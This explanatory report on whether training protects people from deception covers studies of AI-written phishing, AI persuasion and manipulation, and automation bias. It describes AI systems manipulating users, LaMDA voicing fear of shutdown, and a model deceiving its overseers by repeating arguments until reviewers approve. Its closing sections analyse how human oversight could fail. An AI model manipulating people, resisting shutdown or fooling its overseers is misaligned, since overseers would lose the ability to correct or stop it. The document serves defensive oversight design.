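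Help-desk staff face a similar problem when a caller pretends to be an employee who can't log in. In a 2025 lawsuit, the bleach manufacturer Clorox alleged that workers at Cognizant, the company running its help desk, had given a hacker new login details in 2023 without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says it had only a narrow role and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

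If the allegation is correct, the caller needed only a simple story. Resetting passwords for people who can't log in is routine, and someone trained to be quick and helpful has little reason to find the request odd. Requiring the worker to ring the employee back or confirm with a manager would be a better defence than role training.

### Do knowledgeable people fall for fewer scams?

Surveys, unlike case records, can compare victims with other people. *The Psychology of Scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009), a study for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, found that victims often had better than average knowledge of the scam's subject. People with some knowledge of investments, for example, seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. Victims also reported putting more thought into scam offers than other people did, which counts against carelessness as an explanation. Some hid their decision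 to respond from family and friends, perhaps because they partly suspected a scam.

An American study, the Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), similarly found that victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on financial literacy questions.

These results don't establish that knowledge makes people easier to deceive. Fraudsters look for people with money to invest, and such people tend to know more about investing. Suppose that a knowledgeable investor has a 2% chance of falling for any one fraudulent offer and receives ten of them, while a person who knows nothing about investing has a 5% chance and receives one. The chance of becoming a victim is then:

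knowledgeable investor: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

person with no such knowledge: 5%

A survey of victims would find them unusually knowledgeable, even though knowledge had more than halved their chance of falling for each offer. To test whether knowledge protects people, researchers need to account for how many offers each person received or show everyone the same offers.

Some newer research gives more support to the idea that knowledge protects against fraud. *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2020) found that people who knew more about finance were more likely to detect fraud. The advantage was modest, at about three percentage points for each standard deviation of knowledge. The finding is a correlation, so something else about knowledgeable people could explain it.

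*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence. In its experiments, short online lessons about fraud made people less interested in fraudulent investments, and a reminder seemed to help the effect last. But the participants were members of the public responding to hypothetical offers. Because the lessons were about fraud itself, the result also supports awareness training more than role training.

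### Testing the overconfidence account

Knowledge could do harm through overconfidence. If professionals are as overconfident in tasks close to their expertise as Kahneman and Klein warn, they may ask for fewer second opinions and skip checks they consider unnecessary.

If this account is right, people who overrate their knowledge should become victims more often than equally knowledgeable people who don't. In *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern, in which overconfidence about financial knowledge was a risk factor for fraud. However, declining memory or reasoning could make older people both overconfident and easier to deceive. The participants were also older members of the public, so the result may not apply to a 40-year-old nurse or banker at work.

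The account also implies that victims skip checks because they feel sure of themselves, which fits the cases above less well. Hanes fits best, since he was a successful banker who kept believing in the investment after it had taken his savings. But he was also desperate to recover his losses, and a less confident man might have been just as desperate. His subordinates seem to have lacked the confidence to challenge him. The Arup employee had doubts but accepted false reassurance, and there is no evidence in the court papers that Slater thought he was good at spotting spies.

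Three cases can't refute the account, particularly since nobody measured how confident these people were beforehand. An employer could test it fairly cheaply by asking staff to predict how many of ten phishing emails they would identify, giving them a quiz containing ten, and then sending them simulated lures over the following months. If overconfidence matters, staff who overestimated their score should fall for the lures more often than colleagues who got the same score but predicted a lower one. To find out whether role training produces the overconfidence, the employer could run the same test on new recruits before and after they qualify, alongside a control group whose training starts later.

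### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's latest annual figures show that business email compromise remains very expensive.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by about 16% in 2025 and losses by 10%. Only investment fraud cost victims more, at $8.6 billion. The FBI counts only the complaints it receives, so the increase could mean that criminals deceived more people or that more victims reported the fraud. The totals don't show how many fraudulent requests staff refused, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

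The figures also mix professionals with private citizens. The report presents the Missouri property buyer as a victim of business email compromise, although the buyer wasn't acting as a finance professional. People aged 60 or over made 18% of the complaints in this category, and the FBI notes that they may have been reporting for a business or for themselves. The published totals don't break complaints down by the victim's occupation or training, so an employer can't use them to judge whether trained finance staff do better than anyone else, or whether a national increase in training has reduced losses.

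The FBI linked only 135 of the 2025 complaints about business email compromise to AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because the FBI only applies the label to complaints that mention AI. It acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The same is probably true of clerks who pay forged invoices, since they can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the email.

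## How AI systems persuade and mislead trained people

A clerk who pays a forged invoice would gain little from knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the email, because a call to the supplier would expose the fraud either way. The distinction matters more for training, because AI can mislead people in three ways. A criminal can use it as a tool, for instance to imitate a finance chief's face, as in the Arup fraud. An AI system can also persuade the decision-maker directly in conversation, or give a wrong answer to someone who trusts it.

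Most of the experiments on trained professionals are about wrong AI answers, which aren't deception and usually arouse no strong feeling. The experiments on AI-written lures and AI persuasion have mostly used students and the general public.

### Phishing emails written by AI

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited on and around university campuses and randomly divided into four groups. One group received an ordinary spam email, lightly adapted to get past filters, and 12% clicked the link. Another received emails written by human experts, and 54% clicked. A third received emails from an automated tool that searched the web for each person, compiled a profile of their work, interests and colleagues, and wrote a message to suit. In that group, 54%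 also clicked. The fourth received emails from the same tool, but a person could step in to improve its work, and 56% clicked.

The experts and the AI tied, but with about 25 people in each group, their true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) points out that there is little evidence from tests where both the person and the AI tailor their messages to individuals. That gap may matter little to criminals, who seldom have time to research hundreds of targets by hand.

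The same emails would probably get fewer clicks at work. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails as part of a study, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers who knew something about them. The gap between 12% and 54% is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because all four groups had the same expectations.

AI had done worse a year earlier, when *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of expert rules. The human-written emails did better in that test than in the 2024 one, so the click rates in the two tests aren't directly comparable, but by 2024 AI-written emails no longer did worse than human-written ones. The 2024 tool ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much more capable models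 have since replaced both, so a tool built today would probably write better phishing emails.

Neither test compared trained staff with untrained staff. The results still matter for training because, in the workplace trials, the choice of lure mattered far more than the lesson. An attacker with software that writes a convincing lure for every employee can avoid sending weak ones.

AI also makes repeated attempts cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable against large audiences. Suppose a course cuts an employee's chance of falling for a phishing email from 10% to 5%. An attacker who can now afford to send two emails instead of one has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) of succeeding at least once, which cancels nearly all of the course's benefit.

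Defenders can also use AI to detect phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which few offices would tolerate. Such a filter protects staff but doesn't make them better at resisting the phishing emails it misses.

### When the AI does the persuading

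In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human and AI persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than humans who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results from other comparisons. AI was at least as persuasive as people in some studies and less persuasive in others, and the paper finds that the circumstances explain much of the variation. It is safer to conclude that AI can match a motivated human persuader than that it will always beat one.

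In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. According to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts the replies were, rather than on the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. An operator trained to stay calm with a weeping caller may have no special defence against a stream of plausible facts, some of them false. Because size wasn't the main factor, newer models aren't automatically more persuasive, although developers can make a model more persuasive by training it to persuade.

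Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 10,101 online crowd workers in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

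On public policy, the conversations shifted more opinions than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign petitions, but had no clear effect on donations. On investments, they changed more minds and led more people to stake their bonus. They worked less well on health, where one version of the AI was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a company that tests a model only on Americans could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

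The experiment comes fairly close to comparing emotional persuasion with plain persuasion. In half of the AI conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of replies in the manipulative version contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% in the other. Yet the manipulative version was not significantly more persuasive.

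Instructing the model to manipulate people did make it more effective on some other measures, such as getting them to reverse their preference between supplements. Still, a model that mostly argues seems able to achieve much of what a model that frightens people can. If so, training people to stay calm would address only part of the problem. However, the stakes were low, and strong fear over a large sum of money might have had more effect.

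Manipulative advice can also lead people to choose against their own interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to consult either a neutral or a manipulative AI about financial and emotional decisions. The manipulative advisers shifted significantly more people towards the harmful options. But the decisions were hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting the adviser.

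Chatbots can also use emotional pressure without a criminal involved. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play a human user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies from six apps and identified six kinds of emotional manipulation. In one, the chatbot implied that it would suffer if the user left, and in another it ignored the goodbye and kept talking. This part of the research did not measure how well the tactics worked on people. The conversations were also only a few messages long, whereas a lonely employee might talk to the same companion every evening for a year.

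Developers have begun to treat manipulation as a serious risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it alongside cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. But the company's published tests used crowd workers, so they can't show whether a bank officer or a reactor operator would be harder to manipulate.

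### A 15-minute course

One experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has tested training against AI persuasion directly, with 274 American adults. Some took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers, and picked the replies that a scoring system would reward. Some of the examples showed how a model learns to use emotional appeals. The control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money for no particular reason, or recommended a hotel.

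The tutorial reduced people's odds of complying with the chatbot by 42%, but their chance of complying fell by less. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, which is odds of 0.324 ÷ 0.676, or about 0.48. Reducing those odds by 42% gives 0.28, or a chance of about 22%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a chance of about 14% to just under 32%, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

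It is also unclear what people learned. The tutorial raised their scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. The tutorial also appeared to reduce donations to the charity, which suggests that it made people warier in general at least as much as it taught them to recognise manipulation. However, among participants who donated, those who took the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than those in the control group. All the payments were imaginary. The researchers also tested people straight after the tutorial, so the effect might have faded within a week.

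Fan and colleagues also suggest that tests using an AI in place of a human target overestimate how easily AI can persuade people. OpenAI had reported that, in the same task, an AI persuader got GPT-4o to pay in up to 57% of attempts, compared with the 32.4% of people who paid in the experiment's control group.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had worked at Google for about seven years and belonged to its Responsible AI organisation. He was a kind of AI overseer, since his work included talking to LaMDA to test whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. In the conversations he published, LaMDA produced replies describing feelings, including a deep fear of being switched off.

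Lemoine said that his view of LaMDA rested on his religious beliefs, and he did not claim to have proved it scientifically. He argued that science has no agreed definition of sentience. He told the *Post*, "I know a person when I talk to it." He wanted Google to look for better tests and to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. In a 2023 essay for *Newsweek*, he also cited LaMDA's behaviour as evidence. He wrote that it behaved anxiously as well as producing sentences about anxiety, and that under enough emotional pressure it broke a rule against giving religious advice.

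Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July 2022. Most AI researchers who commented also disagreed with him, usually arguing that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing will reproduce the way anxious people talk and act, whether or not it feels anything. This objection weakens his evidence considerably but doesn't prove him wrong, because a system that did have feelings might produce the same replies.

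Lemoine and his critics at Google all had technical knowledge of how such systems produce words, but they disagreed about whether anything in that process amounts to feeling. The case is a poor example of an expert being fooled, because nobody seems to have set out to deceive Lemoine and no agreed test could show he was mistaken. But it shows that someone who tests AI for a living can come to care about a system's welfare and act on its behalf. Lemoine even invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA. An overseer who felt the same about a manipulative system would have a reason of conscience to resist switching it off.

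Other Google employees talked to LaMDA without reaching Lemoine's conclusion. His case became famous partly because it was unusual, so it can't show how common such beliefs are among people who test AI.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, chosen at random.

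Doctors offered sound ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors were in three of the six cases. If scores fell only in those three, they fell by about 28 points there. The drop was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

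These doctors lost 14 points despite twenty hours of AI training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the training as well as the errors.

Doctors may not notice how much they depend on AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested it and 40.0% when the system was wrong. They reported more confidence with the system switched on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence didn't match the system's accuracy.

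### What experience adds

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest estimate of how much experience helps. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Loss in percentage points |
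|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced radiologists lost about two-fifths less accuracy than the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced group did hardly better than the inexperienced group, so any protection may take many years to develop. The groups were small, and people who stay in radiology for decades may differ from those who leave.

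Experience probably helps here for the same reason that knowledge of Valium may have helped the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study. A specialist who knows what a mammogram should look like can reject a bad suggestion without having to judge the adviser. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on trained pathology experts, participants relied more on AI under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

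Apparent evidence can make a wrong answer much harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with cited sources and let them revise their responses. The system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, leading doctors to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

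The researchers looked separately at the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors may have judged them more favorably on questions where they were already unsure. But a deceiver who controls an AI system could easily make it cite real sources that only seem to support a false answer, and checking that the sources exist wouldn't expose the deception.

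These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and that this effect was particularly strong among physicians when the AI's explanation came first.

Professionals can also resist bad advice by ignoring advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI cut accuracy by 7 percentage points for professionals in a dermatology task and by 17 points for non-experts in an art task. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, professionals kept their own answer 85% of the time and non-experts 67%. But when participants were wrong and the AI was right, professionals accepted the correction only 10% of the time and non-experts 31%. The tasks differed,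 so training may not explain the gap. Among the non-experts, those who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. A test that uses only wrong advice therefore can't show whether someone judges advice well or simply ignores it.

### Cadets and the public

The nearest thing to a comparison of trained and untrained people comes from West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task earlier. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

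In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The cadets' training may deserve some of the credit, since West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI and its mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%. That is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores,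 but five questions are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets were also about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for an algorithm, which suggests confidence in their own judgement more than any special understanding of AI. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still being tested (4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. It is sensible to consider an adviser's testing record, but a deceiver could invent a good one.

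It isn't clear whether the cadets were also more likely to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. However, the 516 trials they count for the cadets almost exactly match the number expected if they had included every easier trial with AI advice. That would include trials in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch, so the 45% probably overstates how often people rejected a useful correction.

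West Point cadets are open to some kinds of influence, as the email from the invented colonel showed. But an algorithm that offers a second opinion has no rank, and nobody had trained the cadets to obey it.

A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries did the aircraft task. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. If knowledge causes the pattern, a short introductory course could make staff trust AI more.

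That remains uncertain, because the study compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Switching was also not always a mistake, since much of the advice was correct. Only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the low figure for experts is the least certain part of the curve.

### What better models change

Most of these experiments used now-outdated AI systems or suggestions that the researchers wrote. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

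Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and a the share of wrong answers that its user accepts. The share of all answers that mislead the user is then:

e × a

Suppose a better model reduces the rate of false answers from 10% to 2%, while the user's growing trust raises the share of false answers they accept from 40% to 80%. The share of all answers that mislead the user falls from 4% to 1.6%, so the user is better off as long as the mistakes are accidental. But if someone gains control of the model and chooses when it gives a false answer, its low error rate no longer protects the user, who will accept the false answer 80% of the time.

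## What human oversight of AI can ask of the overseer

The overseer is responsible for catching false answers that serve somebody's purpose when a usually reliable model gives them. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, refuse or stop what it does. An overseer might be a bank officer who approves a model's lending decisions, or an engineer who decides whether an AI agent may run a program on customers' data.

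The experiments studied nurses, soldiers, office staff and doctors. None tested emotional lures on working AI overseers, so conclusions about overseers have to be drawn by analogy with those groups.

### The argument against relying on one person

People can still be deceived after professional training, and a capable AI system can find out what moves a particular person. Oversight that depends on one person's ability to resist deception is therefore weak.

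There is good evidence that training does not make people immune to being misled. Trained people kept failing in the phishing trials, and even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. It would be surprising if people overseeing AI were immune. But someone who is not immune might still fail only once in 10,000 attempts, and no study gives the failure rate for overseers.

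The claim that AI can find what moves a particular person is less well supported. The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues tested profiled its targets, but in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, facts mattered more than tailoring. None of these experiments let a model work with one person for months and learn which appeals succeed.

The argument does not depend on this claim, though. A system that keeps producing plausible reasons until one works gets the same approval as a system that has studied its overseer. The argument requires only that a capable system can fool a given overseer some of the time and has many chances. An engineer who reviews 50 requests a day makes more decisions in a morning than the San Diego trial tested per employee in eight months.

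The argument also assumes that something is trying to deceive the overseer. Most AI errors are accidental, and one imperfect reviewer is useful against those. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of oversight that worked, including British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. The conclusion applies where a criminal controls the model, or where the model pursues an aim its overseer would reject. In those cases, the false answers can come when the reviewer is least likely to notice them.

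### How an overseer differs from a clerk

AI overseers are easier to protect than hospital staff in some ways. An attacker targeting a hospital's network can write to thousands of employees and needs only one to click. A company might have just six people who can approve a model's riskiest actions. If each person has a 5% chance of falling for a lure, sending one to each of the six has a 26% chance of fooling at least one of them, compared with more than 99% for a hundred office staff. The company can also choose its six carefully, although failures in San Diego were only mildly concentrated in the same people, so a clean record is limited evidence that someone will resist future lures.

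The overseer can also check records of the commands an AI agent ran and the files it changed, whereas Hofling's nurses had only the caller's word. If the agent reports that a program passed its tests, the overseer can open the test results. This is probably the overseer's biggest advantage over the nurses, provided that separate software keeps the records, since a model's summary of its own work gives the overseer only the model's word.

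Someone also has to read and understand the records. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that transparency and explanations don't guarantee that overseers will understand a system or intervene reliably. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly.

Other differences make the overseer's position worse. A call to the real finance chief would probably have stopped the Arup fraud by exposing the impostor. An AI system that asks its overseer for permission is usually the same system the overseer works with every day, so confirming its identity doesn't help. The overseer has to find out whether its account is true, which is usually harder.

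An overseer's contact with an AI is also long and mostly pleasant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts as well as novices become complacent and monitor automated systems too little. David Slater sent his first secret only three weeks after the first message quoted in his indictment. An assistant that has spent a year helping someone meet deadlines would have plenty of goodwill to draw on, whether or not anyone designed it to build goodwill.

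Finally, overseers seldom learn that they were wrong. A bank officer who approves a model's rejection of a good borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid the loan. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose maker promises that it will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised minimum. The overseer still has to judge whether this was unfair, and sensible people could disagree.

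People may learn very little from practice without such feedback. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked.

When the facts are easy to check, an overseer with good records is probably harder to deceive than a clerk checking an invoice. But the overseer may be worse off when judging whether a model's plan is wise or safe, because the deception might never be discovered, whereas the clerk's employer will learn of a forged invoice when the real supplier asks for its money.

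### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

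The Act separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority and support matter as much as training. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer with responsibility but no real power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, and may become a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

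For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, including education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant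 to show companies how to comply, and it concerned quality management. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, until late 2027, contracts will have to settle whether a promised human fallback is real.

The duty concerning automation bias looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment, while the Act places the explicit duty of awareness on the provider. A provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce the bias, but a breach would be hard to prove. A single bad decision can't show that someone relied too much on a machine, so experts would have to look for signs such as approvals made too quickly.

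Awareness may not help much. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 14 doesn't mention the different problem of an overseer who lets a system keep running because she feels sorry for it.

### Do professionals correct a biased system?

Some of the evidence that most challenges the European Commission's approach comes from its own researchers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the recommendations 55% of the time, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

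The participants were personnel and banking staff making decisions like those they make at work, so their role training evidently didn't lead them to reject the biased advice more often. But discrimination is hard to recognise from single cases, because one unfair rejection looks much like a fair one. Some participants may also have recognised it and not objected. The European Commission reports that, in interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

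*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often the clinicians made errors or whether they would have done better without the AI.

How regulators test human oversight will partly determine what the law counts as effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who rubber-stamps a machine's outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even though they are formally part of the decision. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects tests to range from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has a training certificate, but finding out whether the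 overseer would press the button takes an experiment.

### Training, distance and delay

Recognition training, the most obvious remedy, has had modest results. Lie-detection courses helped a little, and German office staff lost about half of what they had learned about phishing within four months. An overseer's training could improve on this by supplying the missing feedback. Airports already do something similar by using software to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, because screeners who rarely see real threats tend to miss them (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

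An employer could plant false recommendations among a model's real ones in the same way, and promptly tell overseers which ones they had missed. The employer could also measure how often overseers miss them. As with simulated phishing, though, a deceiver could use tricks that the employer hadn't used.

The employer could help the overseer stay composed by limiting emotional contact with the system. The overseer might receive each request on a form instead of in a chat. The form would list the proposed action, the risks and the relevant records, leaving little room for a plea. None of the persuasion experiments tested such a limit, so its value is a guess, and it would do less against a system that persuades by supplying facts. An overseer who can't ask questions may also miss a danger that a conversation would have revealed. As a compromise, one person could question the system while another,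 who hasn't seen the conversation, decides from the records.

A compulsory delay should help against fear and urgency, which usually subside, but affection and hope can last much longer. Slater sent secrets on two dates more than two weeks apart, and Shan Hanes wired his bank's money away over more than five weeks, so an overnight delay would probably not have stopped either of them. Delays should apply only to approving an action. If stopping the system is safe, any overseer should be able to do so at once.

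Rotation limits how long one person spends with the system, but it can replace an overly trusting overseer with an inexperienced one. New employees at the 20 European subsidiaries fell for phishing about three times as often as their colleagues. Rotating among experienced overseers avoids this problem. While away from the system, they could do the underlying work without AI, which would also address Gaube and colleagues' worry that people who rely on AI lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

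### Two reviewers, one persuader

Nuclear weapons crews use two-person control, and an AI company could similarly require two people to approve a risky action. Suppose deceptive requests fool each reviewer 10% of the time. As in the example of the two reactor operators, a request then fools both reviewers 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, a request that fools the first reviewer has a 55% chance of fooling the second, instead of 10%. The difference grows when the AI system can try again. The last column assumes that the attempts are independent.

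| Who must approve | One deceptive request succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 88% |
| Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 1% | 18% |

A correlation of 0.5 may sound as though the reviewers must be copying each other, but two people who never speak can reach it. Imagine that nine times out of ten the system has only a weak argument, which fools each reviewer 3% of the time. The tenth time it has a strong one, which fools each of them 73% of the time. Each reviewer's average failure rate is still 10%. The chance that the system fools both is:

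0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73² ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between the reviewers' errors, entirely because both hear the same argument from the same persuader. Adding a third reviewer would reduce the risk only to about 3.9%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were fully independent. If the system could identify its strong arguments and used only those, it would fool both of the original reviewers 53% of the time.

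Shared training also makes two reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes. If both learned on the same course to trust an answer that cites real sources, a system that cites real but irrelevant sources may satisfy both. Reviewers with different training are more likely to be suspicious of different things.

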